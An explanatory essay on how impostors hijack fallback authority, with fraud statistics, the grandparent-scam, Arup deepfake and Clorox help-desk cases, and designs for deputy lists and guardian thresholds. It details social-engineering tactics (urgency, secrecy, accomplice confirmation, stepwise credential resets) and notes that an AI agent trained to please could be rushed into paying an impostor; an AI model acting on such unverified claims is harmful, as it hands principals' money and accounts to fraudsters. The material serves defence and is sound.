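# Impersonated stand-ins: how fallback authority is hijacked, and how people and AI agents can check it

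## What fallback authority is and why impostors use it

Fallback authority is the power to decide for someone else that takes effect only when that person is absent, incapacitated or locked out of their own accounts. Families and companies depend on it. A daughter pays her father's rent while he is in intensive care, a deputy signs while the finance director is on a plane, and an email provider uses a recovery process to let a customer who has lost her phone back into her account. An AI agent that handles someone's mail and money also needs rules for fallback authority.

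A woman might, for example, leave an AI assistant to run her email and pay her bills while she is abroad for two weeks. On the fourth day, the assistant gets a message from an unfamiliar address. The sender says that she is the traveller's sister, that the traveller is in hospital after an accident and cannot speak, and that the hospital wants a bill paid that afternoon. The assistant could make the payment within seconds, but it has written to the traveller and received no answer.

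The traveller is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, acts. A substitute is someone entitled to decide for the principal when the principal cannot. Before leaving, a careful principal writes down a fallback chain, an ordered list of the people or processes to which authority passes, with the condition for each step. The traveller's chain might name her husband if she has not answered for a day, and her solicitor if her husband does not answer either. The sender of the message is a claimant, someone who says they are a substitute but has not yet been checked. A claimant whose claim to identity or authority is false is an impostor. Even the traveller's real sister, writing about a real accident, is an impostor if she claims a power over the bank account that the traveller never gave her, even if she means well.

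The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, was already warning about this story in an audio message archived in 2013. The FTC described a relative who is in hospital, has been mugged, or is in jail abroad, and needs money at once.

### Four claims in one message

The sender makes four claims in what reads as a single plea for help, and each can be false while the other three are true.

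| Claim | In the sister's message | How it could be false on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The traveller cannot answer for herself | She is awake on the ward, and her phone is charging |
| Identity | The sender is her sister | A stranger read about the accident online and opened an address in the sister's name |
| Authority | The sister may order payments from this account | The traveller gave that power to her husband alone |
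| Urgency | The bill cannot wait for anyone to check | The hospital would happily send an invoice next month |

Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the others. A sender who can name the family dog has given some evidence of who she is, but none about whether the traveller can come to the phone or who may spend the traveller's money.

Impostors work against this separation by wrapping the four claims in a pretext, an invented story that makes the request seem normal, and pushing the listener to accept it whole. The FTC's consumer guide *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* lists the common features of such calls. The caller insists that the matter is urgent, tells the target that nobody else can help, and may ask for secrecy. Urgency leaves the target no time to test the other three claims. A target who believes nobody else can help will not think of ringing the husband or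 anyone else in the fallback chain. Secrecy keeps the target from checking with relatives who know where the traveller is.

The FTC adds that some callers claim to be a lawyer, police officer or doctor working with the family member. These callers base their authority on a profession instead of kinship, and they do not have to imitate a particular person.

### Why a stand-in is easier to fake than the principal

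Impersonating the traveller herself is hard. The assistant may hold years of her mail, and it has a record of how she writes, which devices she uses and whom she usually pays. A message that doesn't fit this record is suspect. The traveller is also using the same channels, so she may notice the intrusion and object.

The assistant may have only a few birthday greetings from the sister, or nothing, so it has little to compare the message with. The pretext also explains whatever looks odd, since an unfamiliar number, clumsy typing and a refusal to chat are what one would expect from a frightened person in a hospital corridor. The same details would count against a message from the principal.

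People who answer the phone themselves could also once rely on recognizing a familiar voice. The FTC now tells them not to trust the voice, because a caller with a short audio clip and a voice-cloning program can sound just like a family member. A caller who pretends to be the doctor doesn't need a clip, because the person answering probably doesn't know the doctor's voice.

The principal's silence can also help the impostor. The obvious way to test the sister's story is to ask the traveller, so the FTC advises people to contact the relative on a number they know to be right. An answer from the traveller would end the fraud, but if she doesn't pick up, her silence seems to support the story, and the person checking has to decide how much weight to give it.

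An observation supports a story only to the extent that it is more likely if the story is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that the traveller fails to answer within an hour one time in ten when all is well, and always fails to answer when she is unconscious. If the only alternative to a real emergency is an impostor who struck at a random moment, her silence multiplies the odds of an emergency by ten. But if the impostor knew her itinerary and waited until her flight had taken off, she would be silent whether the story was true or false, so her silence leaves the odds unchanged. This is induced unreachability, meaning an absence that the attacker has caused, prolonged or timed the attack to use. The assistant cannot tell from the silence alone which kind of impostor it might be dealing with, so it should treat the factor of ten as a ceiling. The better-informed attacker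 is plausible, since scammers gather personal details from social media and from relatives' hacked email, according to the FTC, and travel plans turn up in both.

If the relative does not answer, the FTC advises calling another family member or a friend, even if the caller asked for secrecy. This amounts to using an unwritten fallback chain, which a person can improvise from memory. An AI assistant can draw only on the people named in its records and instructions, and an impostor who has had access to the mailbox may know them equally well.

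### Two ways of getting it wrong

If the assistant mistakes an impostor for a genuine substitute and pays them, it has made a false acceptance, and the traveller can lose her savings. If it turns away the real sister, who has the authority, it has made a false rejection, and the traveller can be left without help just when she needs the arrangement she set up.

Accepting fewer impostors tends to mean rejecting more genuine substitutes, and vice versa, because the two look much alike in an emergency. Genuine substitutes write from borrowed phones, have no paperwork with them, and are in a hurry. A rule strict enough to stop impostors who show these signs will also stop some genuine substitutes.

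Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 claims come from genuine substitutes and 100 from impostors. A loose rule accepts anyone who knows the principal's date of birth and hotel. It lets in 40 impostors and turns away 18 genuine substitutes. A strict rule requires the claimant to answer a call to a number that the principal recorded before leaving. It lets in 3 impostors and turns away 135 genuine substitutes, most of whom have lost that phone or left it at home. Compared with the loose rule, the strict one prevents 37 false acceptances but causes 117 more false rejections. It is the better choice if a false acceptance does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a false rejection (117 divided by 37).

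That threshold depends heavily on how common impostors are. If the error rates stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, the strict rule prevents about 4 false acceptances and adds about 129 false rejections. A false acceptance would then have to be about 35 times as harmful as a false rejection to justify the strict rule. It may well be that harmful when the claimant orders a savings account emptied, but it isn't when the request concerns a small phone bill. This is a reason to vary the strictness of the check with what the claimant asks for.

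A check that better separates impostors from genuine substitutes, such as one the principal agreed with her sister in advance, can reduce both errors at once. A waiting period before the authority takes effect gives the principal a chance to object, but it also delays genuine substitutes.

### The scale of the losses

It is hard to say how common these impostors are. The fullest recent count of online fraud in the United States is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its closest category to the false deputy is business email compromise, in which criminals break into or imitate email accounts, phone numbers or virtual meetings to get money transferred.

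| FBI category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.047 billion |
| All complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Business email compromise that mentions AI | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud that mentions AI | 626 | $19.0 million |
| "Distress" scams | no count published | over $5 million |

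Business email compromise makes up about 2.5 per cent of the complaints and nearly 15 per cent of the losses. The average loss is roughly $123,000 per complaint, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. Its losses rose by a tenth from 2024, but they were already $2.95 billion in 2023, so the category is large and fairly steady.

The AI figures need more care because the FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI. The count therefore includes people who lost money in fake AI trading schemes but misses people who never suspected that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI compares that sum with the more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most of those fraudsters had used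 no AI. The FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't show whether these losses are rising.

The last row of the table comes closest to measuring losses from cloned voices of relatives. The FBI describes distress scams as calls that use voice cloning to mimic a loved one in trouble. It puts the losses at over $5 million but doesn't make clear whether every case involved a clone. In its description, the cloned voice also belongs to the person in trouble, whereas the false sister speaks for someone else. The FBI notes, however, that scammers are extending the method to other family members and close friends.

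All these figures count only what people reported, and most victims report nothing. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to a committee of Congress, cited research in which only 4.8 per cent of the victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes consumer complaints. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated that fraud of all kinds could have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, when they reported a little over $12 billion. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its figures for the total, for cryptocurrency and for AI-enabled fraud are all about 7.1 times the FBI's.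 That suggests it applied the same multiplier to every kind of fraud, but nobody has shown that the family of a supposed hospital patient reports fraud as often as a cheated investor does.

Even if more victims reported their losses, the data would not show how much of the money was lost through fallback authority, because neither the FTC nor the FBI publishes a category for it. The FTC (2026) put reported losses to impostor scams at $3.5 billion in 2025, including nearly $1 billion lost to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government. It gave no separate figure for false relatives or other stand-ins. Adding the FTC's and FBI's totals would not help, because the FBI's IC3 contributes reports to the FTC's database, so some losses would be counted twice.

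The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type. It counts a false grandson as confidence and romance fraud, along with fake online fiancés. A false deputy would most likely count as business email compromise, which also includes cases where nobody claims to be standing in for an absent person. In one such case, as the FBI describes it, an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to close on a property in March 2025 and received an email from the "title company" with instructions to wire over $1.3 million.

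## How the attacks run: false relatives, false executives and false account owners

Three well-documented cases show how impostors carry out these attacks. In the first, callers posed as jailed grandchildren and their lawyers. In the second, someone posed as the finance chief of the engineering firm Arup. In the third, a stranger phoned a help desk and, according to the cleaning-products company Clorox, obtained employees' passwords. Arup and the Hong Kong police agree on the outline of the Arup case. Much of what follows about the other two cases, both American, is alleged and has not yet been decided in court.

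### The grandchild and the lawyer

In February 2025 a federal grand jury in Vermont indicted 25 Canadians over what prosecutors call a "grandparent scam". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, helped to investigate, and its *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) gives the prosecutors' summary of the charges. The prosecutors allege that the group phoned elderly people in Vermont and more than 40 other states from call centres in and around Montreal between the summer of 2021 and June 2024, and defrauded them of more than $21 million. When Canadian police searched several of the call centres on 4 June 2024, they found many of the defendants making calls to Virginia.

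Prosecutors had already charged nine other people over the same scheme when they announced charges against seven more in May 2026 (IRS, *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged*, 2026). This brought the total to at least 41 defendants, who are presumed innocent unless convicted.

Prosecutors in Massachusetts describe a very similar operation in the Dominican Republic and have charged 13 people. The US Department of Justice says more than 400 victims lost over $5 million, or roughly $12,500 each. The victims' average age was 84. In the court filing, The Independent reports, the two main roles are the "opener", who plays the grandchild, and the "closer", who plays the grandchild's attorney.

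The opener claims to be the victim's grandchild and adds urgency by saying that police have arrested him after a car crash and he needs money for bail. He has the hardest role because he has to pass for someone the victim knows. TribLive quotes an FTC warning that such callers may speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different. They may also know little about the person they are imitating. The IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026) describes call lists that police found on the desk of one defendant, Jimmy Ylimaki, who has pleaded not guilty. The lists gave the names, addresses, phone numbers, ages and annual incomes of elderly Americans, but the description mentions no facts about their grandchildren. A question about something only the real grandchild knew might have exposed the opener. Calling the grandchild on his usual number would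 have been better, since he was not in jail and could probably have answered.

The opener then hands the call to the closer, who plays an attorney. The call now includes a claim of absence, because the grandchild no longer speaks for himself, and a claim of authority, because the "attorney" says he acts for the grandchild and knows what has to be paid. As with a caller who plays a doctor, the victim has no familiar voice to compare with his. She trusts the lawyer because her grandson seemed to introduce him, and the lawyer's involvement makes her trust her grandson's story more.

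The Maine Wire (2025) reports that in the Massachusetts case the opener also gave victims a phone number for a supposed public defender, a lawyer the state provides to people who cannot afford one. A cautious victim who dialled it may have thought she was checking the story, but she was calling an accomplice. She needed an out-of-band check, which uses a channel that the claimant neither chose nor supplied. For example, she could have looked up the number of the public defender's office or the court herself and asked whether anyone there had heard of the arrest.

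The caller then demands secrecy. WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* reports that callers in the Vermont case often told victims a "gag order" barred them from telling other relatives. In Massachusetts, the opener asked the grandparent to keep quiet to spare the grandchild embarrassment. Neither excuse is evidence for any of the four claims. A court may restrict what the people involved in a case tell the public, but it would be unlikely to forbid a grandmother to call her own daughter. The FTC's advice to call a relative anyway applies here, and an AI agent can follow a stricter rule that no unchecked claimant can stop it from writing to its principal or to the people in the fallback chain.

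Later the same day, a "bail bondsman" comes to the victim's home, claiming the authority to collect the cash. Because he is already on his way, she has little time to think. Using cash also avoids a bank transfer, which staff might have questioned or delayed. The fraud would have ended here if the victim had refused to give money to anyone the callers sent and offered to pay at the courthouse instead. According to WBHM, callers allegedly went back to some victims several times. Having paid once may make a second request feel more normal, but it is not evidence that either request was genuine.

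The callers worked from a script that they refined over time, according to court records in the Ylimaki case. A family that has learned to distrust stories about car crashes may therefore be unprepared for a different story. Whatever the story is, the family can check it by calling the grandchild and looking up the court.

### A meeting full of false colleagues

In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer (CFO). The sender wanted him to carry out a secret transaction, police told the South China Morning Post.

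The sender claimed to be the CFO, and the authority seemed to come with that identity. CFOs do make decisions about money, so an employee who believes the claim is likely to accept the order too. But even the real CFO might not have the authority to order secret payments outside the company's usual approvals. The employee could have checked the sender's identity by calling the CFO's number in the company directory, and the authority by asking whoever normally approves large payments. The sender didn't need to pretend that the CFO was out of reach, because an employee who believes a deal is secret already has a reason not to ask around.

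The employee at first suspected that the message was phishing, a fraudulent message disguised as one from a trusted sender, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024). He dropped his doubts after joining a video conference in which the other people looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. Gangcuangco, in *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*, quotes Baron Chan Shun-ching of the Hong Kong police as saying that everyone the employee saw was fake. The fraudsters had used deepfakes, which are synthetic video and sound that imitate real people.

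Asking to see someone's face is a reasonable response to a suspicious email. It failed here because the fraudsters controlled the video meeting as well as the email. The number of people in the meeting probably made it more convincing than it should have been. Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine meeting always includes familiar faces, and that one impostor in 20 can fake a colleague on video. Seeing one familiar face then multiplies the odds that the request is genuine by 20. If four faces were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 160,000 (20 × 20 × 20 × 20). But an impostor who can fake one colleague can probably fake four, so the whole meeting still multiplies the odds by only about 20. That figure falls as more impostors get hold of the software.

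The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. They totaled HK$200 million, or $25.6 million, according to Fortune (2024), an average of about $1.7 million each. Approval by a second person who had not been in the meeting and who contacted the CFO independently could have prevented all of them. A limit on single payments may not be enough, because an impostor can ask for many smaller ones, so the running total needs a limit too.

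The Arup employee discovered the fraud when he checked with the UK head office, Fortune reports. If he had checked before the first transfer, Arup would probably have lost nothing. The money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Arup confirmed to Fortune that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, and said they had not compromised any of its internal systems. Intrusion-detection software would have had little to flag, because a real employee made every payment using his own access.

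The case is unusual in its size and its methods. Arup's loss was about 200 times the average for business email compromise in the FBI's 2025 figures, and Hong Kong police said at the time that they had never seen a fake video conference in this kind of fraud. Few of the complaints behind that average mentioned AI. Some victims may have missed a deepfake, but most false executives probably still use only an email or a phone call.

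It is also a borderline example of fallback authority, since the impostor posed as the CFO, not his stand-in. A false deputy whom the employee had never met might have found the deception easier, and "the CFO is travelling and has asked me to handle this" would also have explained the CFO's absence from the meeting.

### The caller who had no password

In account recovery, a help desk often holds the fallback authority and decides whether to let a locked-out owner back in. The caller claims to be the principal, so the claim of absence is about his password rather than a person. This also excuses him from the normal proof of identity, since he cannot be expected to supply a password he says he has forgotten.

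The IT company Cognizant had a contract from 2013 to run Clorox's help desk for employees. In 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court, alleging that a series of calls let criminals into its network in August 2023. The details of the calls below come from Clorox's complaint, mainly as reported in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*.

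Clorox says it had told the help desk never to reset anyone's credentials without first verifying who was asking. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* describes the procedure. The help desk agent had to send the caller to MyID, Clorox's own tool for verifying employees and resetting passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the caller's MyID user name and the name of the caller's manager. After the reset, the agent had to email a confirmation to both the employee and the manager.

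Clorox alleges that the agents did none of this on 11 August. The table lists the caller's requests in order. Clorox says it required the checks in the first two rows. The checks in the other rows are additional precautions a designer could take.

| Caller's request | Claim being made | Check that could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| New password for an employee's account with Okta, a login service | Identity, with the lost password as the reason for having no proof | MyID, or the manager's name and the MyID user name |
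| New password for the company's virtual private network (VPN), its protected connection for remote staff | Identity again, with the same excuse | The same |
| Reset of the employee's multi-factor authentication (MFA), which demands a second proof besides the password | Identity, with a second excuse for having no proof | A call to the phone number already on record |
| A second MFA reset and a second Okta reset, in further calls | Identity, apparently supported by the earlier resets | A limit on resets per day, after which a supervisor takes over |
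| New phone number for the codes that MFA sends by text message | Authority to change how the account recognises its owner | A message to the old number and a delay before the change |
| MFA resets for a second employee, who worked in IT security | The identity of a different person | Confirmation from that employee's manager, whom the agent rings |

The complaint includes three partial transcripts, according to the Reuters report *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, carried by Insurance Journal. In one, the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect." The agent answers, "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?" CPO Magazine reports that the agent offered to wait on the line while the caller tried the new password, and that the caller said he was having trouble with MFA because he was on an old phone. CPO Magazine also reports that the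 calls took place over two days, but The Record reports that they all took place on one.

MFA is meant to keep out a thief who has stolen a password. That protection disappears if one phone call can replace both the password and the second proof, because the help desk agent's judgement is then the only barrier. Honest callers also lose both at once less often than they lose just one. The request for an MFA reset should therefore have made the agent more careful, and Clorox argues that it was a warning sign.

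Changing the phone number also meant that future text-message codes for the account would go to the caller instead of the employee. The employee had been reachable all along, but the help desk had now helped cut her off from her own account. This is induced unreachability, and here the recovery process caused it.

Clorox says the agent never sent the confirmation emails. The one to the employee might not have helped, since the caller may have been able to open her mailbox. The manager's copy would have been harder to intercept, but it would have helped only if the manager read it quickly, because the attack moved fast. According to Clorox, the caller used the first employee's account to gather information and find the colleague in IT security, whose account gave wide access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours and effectively had to take all its systems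 offline.

The company paused manufacturing and went back to processing orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million, including about $49 million for repairs. Most of the rest was lost business. It has received $100 million from insurers.

Cognizant disputes that it is to blame. In a statement to CRN (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*), its spokesman Jeff DeMarrais called Clorox's internal cybersecurity "inept". He said that Cognizant did not manage cybersecurity for Clorox and had "reasonably performed" the narrow set of help desk services it was hired for. The statement doesn't address whether the agents asked the caller to prove who he was. Both companies may be partly right, since an agent may have skipped a simple check and Clorox may have run a network in which a few resets could lead to a shutdown within hours. Rom Carmel,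 who runs a company that sells access controls, told Security Boulevard that Cognizant's defence missed the mark. But he also said that organisations should give accounts wide access only for the short periods when someone needs it, which is a precaution on Clorox's side.

The transcripts are partial, and Clorox chose them. Maxie Reynolds, a security expert not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would need the full versions. She said that if the caller really did no more than ask, it was negligence rather than social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access. It is also unclear how much the required questions would have helped. An outsider can often find out who someone's manager is, so a well-prepared caller who was refused by MyID might have passed half of the fallback check.

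Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported that a California judge threw out the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 but let most of the suit go ahead. No later ruling appears to have been made public by early October 2026.

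At this stage a court asks whether one side's alleged facts would be enough to win if true, so the judge has not found that the agents broke the rules or caused $380 million of damage. The ruling still matters because the contract limited Clorox's claims. According to the law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the 2013 agreement capped the damages Clorox could claim, but made exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. The court declined to strike out the $380 million claim at the outset. It also regarded password and MFA resets as critical security functions rather than minor administrative work. Anyone who hires an outside help desk, or gives the job to an AI agent, would do well to take the same view, because whoever can reset a credential can in effect give the account away.

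### What the three attacks have in common

In each case, something that looked like independent confirmation came from the impostors themselves. The "lawyer" confirmed the "grandchild's" story, and the "colleagues" in the meeting confirmed the CFO's email. The caller to Clorox's help desk had no partner on the line, according to the published transcripts, but each reset made the next one easier. A caller who already has a new password sounds more like an employee, even though the help desk gave it to him a few minutes earlier. A helper weighing a second piece of evidence should ask whether the claimant could have produced it. If so, it adds little, however many people or documents are involved.

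Secrecy kept the victims away from people who could have exposed the fraud. The grandparents were told there was a gag order, and Arup's employee was told the deal was confidential. The Clorox caller is not reported to have asked for secrecy. He may not have needed to, if Clorox is right that the agents never sent the emails that would have alerted the employee and her manager. A forgotten notice can therefore leave an arrangement as vulnerable as a demand for silence does, which is a reason to have the system send notices automatically, so that no helper has to remember them or can be talked out of sending them.

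The helpers also had something to gain from being quick. A grandmother who pays can believe that her grandson will sleep at home that night. An employee who carries out a secret order may feel that the CFO trusts him. A help desk agent who resets a password ends the call with a satisfied caller. Many help desks also measure their staff by how fast they close calls, though it isn't clear whether Cognizant did. An AI agent may be under similar pressure if its developers trained it mainly to complete tasks and please the person it talks to.

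A helper who stops to check has to keep an anxious or important person waiting, while the harm from accepting a false request usually comes later and often falls on someone else. At Arup, a call to London would have taken a few minutes and might have annoyed a real CFO. An employer who wants staff to make that call has to back them when the request turns out to be genuine, because if most requests are genuine, most of the calls will seem unnecessary afterward.

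## Naming substitutes in advance and limiting what they may do

The grandparents in Vermont and the finance employee at Arup had to work out during the attack whose orders to follow. A principal can settle that beforehand, while she is present and nobody is hurrying her, by writing down who may stand in for her, in what order, for which actions, up to what amount and until when. The traveller with the AI assistant might leave this list before her two-week trip (all details are illustrative).

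| Person | When the role begins | What the person may do | Limit | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | She has not answered for a day | Order payments to people and companies she has paid before | £2,000 for the whole period | Day 30 |
| Solicitor | The husband has not answered for a day either | Order payment of her rent and taxes | Whatever remains of the £2,000 | Day 30 |
| Sister | At once | Answer the assistant's questions about where the traveller is | No payments | Day 30 |

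The assistant only has to look for a row in the list that matches the person, the action, the amount and the date. The sister's row allows no payments, so the assistant declines even if she is the real sister and the accident happened, and it doesn't have to accuse her of anything. Without the list, it would have to judge whether a sister may order a hospital payment. That depends on the family, the law and the circumstances, and the impostor is the one describing the circumstances.

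The lookup shows only whether the named person has the authority claimed. The assistant still has to find out whether the traveller is out of reach, and whether someone using the husband's name is the husband. The list makes impersonation harder, though, because an invented person wouldn't be on it. The callers in the grandparent cases could make up a lawyer or a bail bondsman, but here an impostor has to imitate the husband or the solicitor, whose phone numbers the assistant already has. An impostor who has read the list can prepare for that, so the traveller shouldn't keep it in her mailbox.

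A limit on the amount caps the loss if an impostor is accepted, without turning away anyone who asks for less. The limit has to apply to the running total, as the Arup case showed, and to all deputies combined. Otherwise, an impostor could use up the husband's allowance and then start on the solicitor's.

The limits also block some legitimate payments. The husband cannot order payment of a real hospital bill, because his wife has never paid that hospital before. She could add a row for hospitals, but then an impostor could order payment to an invented one. The last day is a similar compromise, because if the authority ended with the trip, it would lapse while she was still on the ward.

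No row lets anyone edit the list, change a phone number on record or switch off messages to the traveller. A deputy with any of these powers could soon give himself the rest. According to Clorox's complaint, changing one phone number was enough to send an employee's login codes to the caller.

### What an impostor gains from each role

The sister's role resembles one that US brokerages offer their customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, tells them to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a "trusted contact person" for each individual customer's account. Under FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information*, the firm may call this person about possible financial exploitation, or to ask about the customer's health, current contact details or who holds a power of attorney. The rule gives the contact no power to trade or withdraw money. FINRA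 explains that a separate rule allows the firm itself to put a temporary hold on a payment if it suspects exploitation of an older or vulnerable customer. Customers may decline to name a contact. ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What a 'Trusted Contact' Is, and Isn't* (2023) reported a survey in which only 38 per cent of respondents had authorised one.

An impostor who passes for the trusted contact gets no money directly, but he may learn something about the account and can give false answers. The most damaging would be a false phone number for the customer or a false name for the holder of the power of attorney, because the firm might then "confirm" an order with an accomplice. The firm should call the contact itself rather than rely on an incoming call, and it should check the answers it gets. A caller who says he is the trusted contact has no authority over the account, because the contact's role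 is only to answer the firm's questions.

A guardian is a person named in advance whose approval counts towards restoring or transferring access. An impostor who fools one guardian still can't restore or transfer access until he has enough approvals.

An impostor who passes for a full deputy, such as the husband, can do everything that row allows. The deputy's row therefore needs the tightest limits, and the traveller can also require a guardian's approval for larger sums. The deputy should not be someone who already handles the money. FINRA restricts brokers from becoming a customer's executor, trustee or holder of a power of attorney, according to FINRA's *Trusted Contact Persons*. Likewise, an AI assistant that makes the payments should not be able to add a row to the list.

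### How many guardians should have to agree

The best early evidence on guardians comes from a 2009 Microsoft paper by Schechter, Egelman and Reeder, *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*. It describes a recovery system for people locked out of their email. The account holder named four "trustees" in advance and had to collect recovery codes from three of them, preferably by phone or in person. A trustee who asked the website for a code had to state why she wanted it and type her name under a pledge. Once one trustee had received the first code, the system alerted the others.

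The researchers invited 43 Hotmail users to try it. Of the 19 who reached at least one trustee, 17 collected all three codes. But 30 people had opened the instructions, and several forgot their trustees, didn't have time or gave up. One participant failed because she had entered invalid email addresses for all four trustees. Of the 18 who got at least two codes, 13 needed the system to remind them who their trustees were. A principal should therefore tell her guardians that she has chosen them and test their contact details before she leaves.

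In a second experiment, trustees received an email from a new account in the participant's name asking for a code. Only 4 of 89 sent one, and 52 of the 89 contacted the participant through another channel, which could alert the participant to the attack. The researchers calculated that if one such warning stops the attack, an impostor has a 0.019 per cent chance of collecting three codes.

The number of approvals to require depends on the risk that an impostor takes over and the risk that the principal is locked out. Suppose a principal has five guardians, and that an impostor can corrupt each with probability 0.05 and the principal can reach each with probability 0.8, all independently. Corrupting a guardian here includes deceiving, bribing or threatening them, or hacking their account. If the rule requires two approvals, the impostor fails by corrupting no guardians (0.95⁵, or 77.4 per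 cent) or exactly one (5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 20.4 per cent), which leaves a 2.3 per cent chance of takeover. The principal is locked out if fewer than two guardians are reachable, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵ + 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴, or 0.7 per cent.

| Approvals required from five guardians | Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance that a genuine recovery fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
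| 3 | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 67.2% |

Going from two approvals to three prevents about 2.1 takeovers per hundred attacks and adds about 5.1 lockouts per hundred genuine recoveries. If attacks and recoveries are equally common, three approvals are the better choice when a takeover does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a lockout, which seems likely for a savings account. Under the same assumption, going from three to four is much harder to justify, because a takeover would have to be about 180 times as harmful as a lockout.

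The figure of 0.8 also depends on the deadline, since a guardian who is easy to reach within a week may be hard to reach this afternoon. Eight of the 17 successful participants in the Microsoft study had their codes in under 100 minutes, while some took days. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026), a review of 77 designs for recovering cryptographic keys, describes a field test in which 18 people each gave physical pieces of a secret to five confidants and later had to retrieve three. Coordinating this could take days or weeks. The review found only three designs with any user study, and none tested people under serious stress, so a real emergency could easily go worse than the table suggests.

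### When guardians fail together

The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if one guardian's failure doesn't make another's more likely. This is often untrue of guardians from one family. Suppose each guardian's risk is still 5 per cent, but 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a single event, such as an impostor taking over the family's group chat and convincing everyone in it. With three approvals required, the chance of takeover rises from 0.12 per cent to about 2 per cent, some 17 times as high. Requiring four or five approvals barely helps, because an impostor who has convinced everyone in the chat can get them all.

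Guardians who are all unavailable at once cause a similar problem by blocking genuine recoveries. If the guardians are all family members and are on the same flight one time in ten, at least a tenth of genuine recoveries will fail, whatever the threshold. A principal can reduce both problems by choosing guardians who don't all know one another and requiring approvals from at least two circles, such as family and work. Each guardian should also contact her directly instead of taking another guardian's word, or the second guardian may repeat the first one's mistake.

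Guardians also connect the accounts of different principals. In *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications*, Gong and Wang (2014) simulated what they called "forest fire attacks", in which attackers take over some accounts and use them to approve the recovery of others, which can then approve still more. Starting from 1,000 well-chosen accounts, the attackers took over about 190,000 on a Flickr network, 660,000 on Google+ and 3.76 million on Twitter. This was close to a worst case, because everyone with at least ten friends used the scheme, the attackers knew everyone's trustees, and no victim recovered an account. When 40 per cent of victims recovered in each round, the number of lost accounts fell by a factor of about ten.

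The most effective defence in the simulation was to limit how many people any one person could serve as trustee. On Twitter this reduced the losses by a factor of up to 53. Gong and Wang also recommended requiring four approvals out of five instead of three, which cut takeovers by roughly another factor of ten. But their model doesn't estimate how many people would be unable to reach enough trustees. A provider with millions of users might accept more lockouts to stop an attack from spreading, but for the single principal in the example above, recovery would fail about one time in four under the stricter requirement.

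### Guardians in deployed services

Facebook ran the best-known guardian scheme. A user of its Trusted Contacts, introduced in 2013, chose three to five friends and needed codes from three of them. Requiring several friends offered no protection if an attacker could get around the software that counted them. In *Secure Fallback Authentication and the Trusted Friend Attack*, Javed, Bletgen and colleagues (2014) attacked the earlier version, Trusted Friends. Facebook ran some of its checks on the user's side, where an attacker could alter them, instead of on its own servers. *Trusted Friend Attack*, a conference talk by Javed, describes one variant of the attack that needed three attackers and another that needed only one. The researchers reported the flaws to Facebook before publishing them.

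Impostors also used the scheme as a pretext. In October 2017 the digital rights group Access Now warned of messages from hacked accounts in which a "friend" said the recipient was one of his Trusted Contacts and asked for a code. The code was actually for resetting the recipient's own password. Most reports came from activists and human rights defenders in the Middle East and North Africa. In the real scheme, trusted contacts had to generate the codes themselves, so someone who knew the procedure could have spotted the trick. Many recipients had probably never learned it, which is another reason to brief guardians when appointing them.

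Facebook announced in 2022 that the feature was "going away soon" and gave no reason, according to WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022), so the closure is poor evidence that guardians don't work. KOB's *Facebook password security* describes the problem this caused for people who no longer had the email address or phone number on record and could no longer turn to a friend for help.

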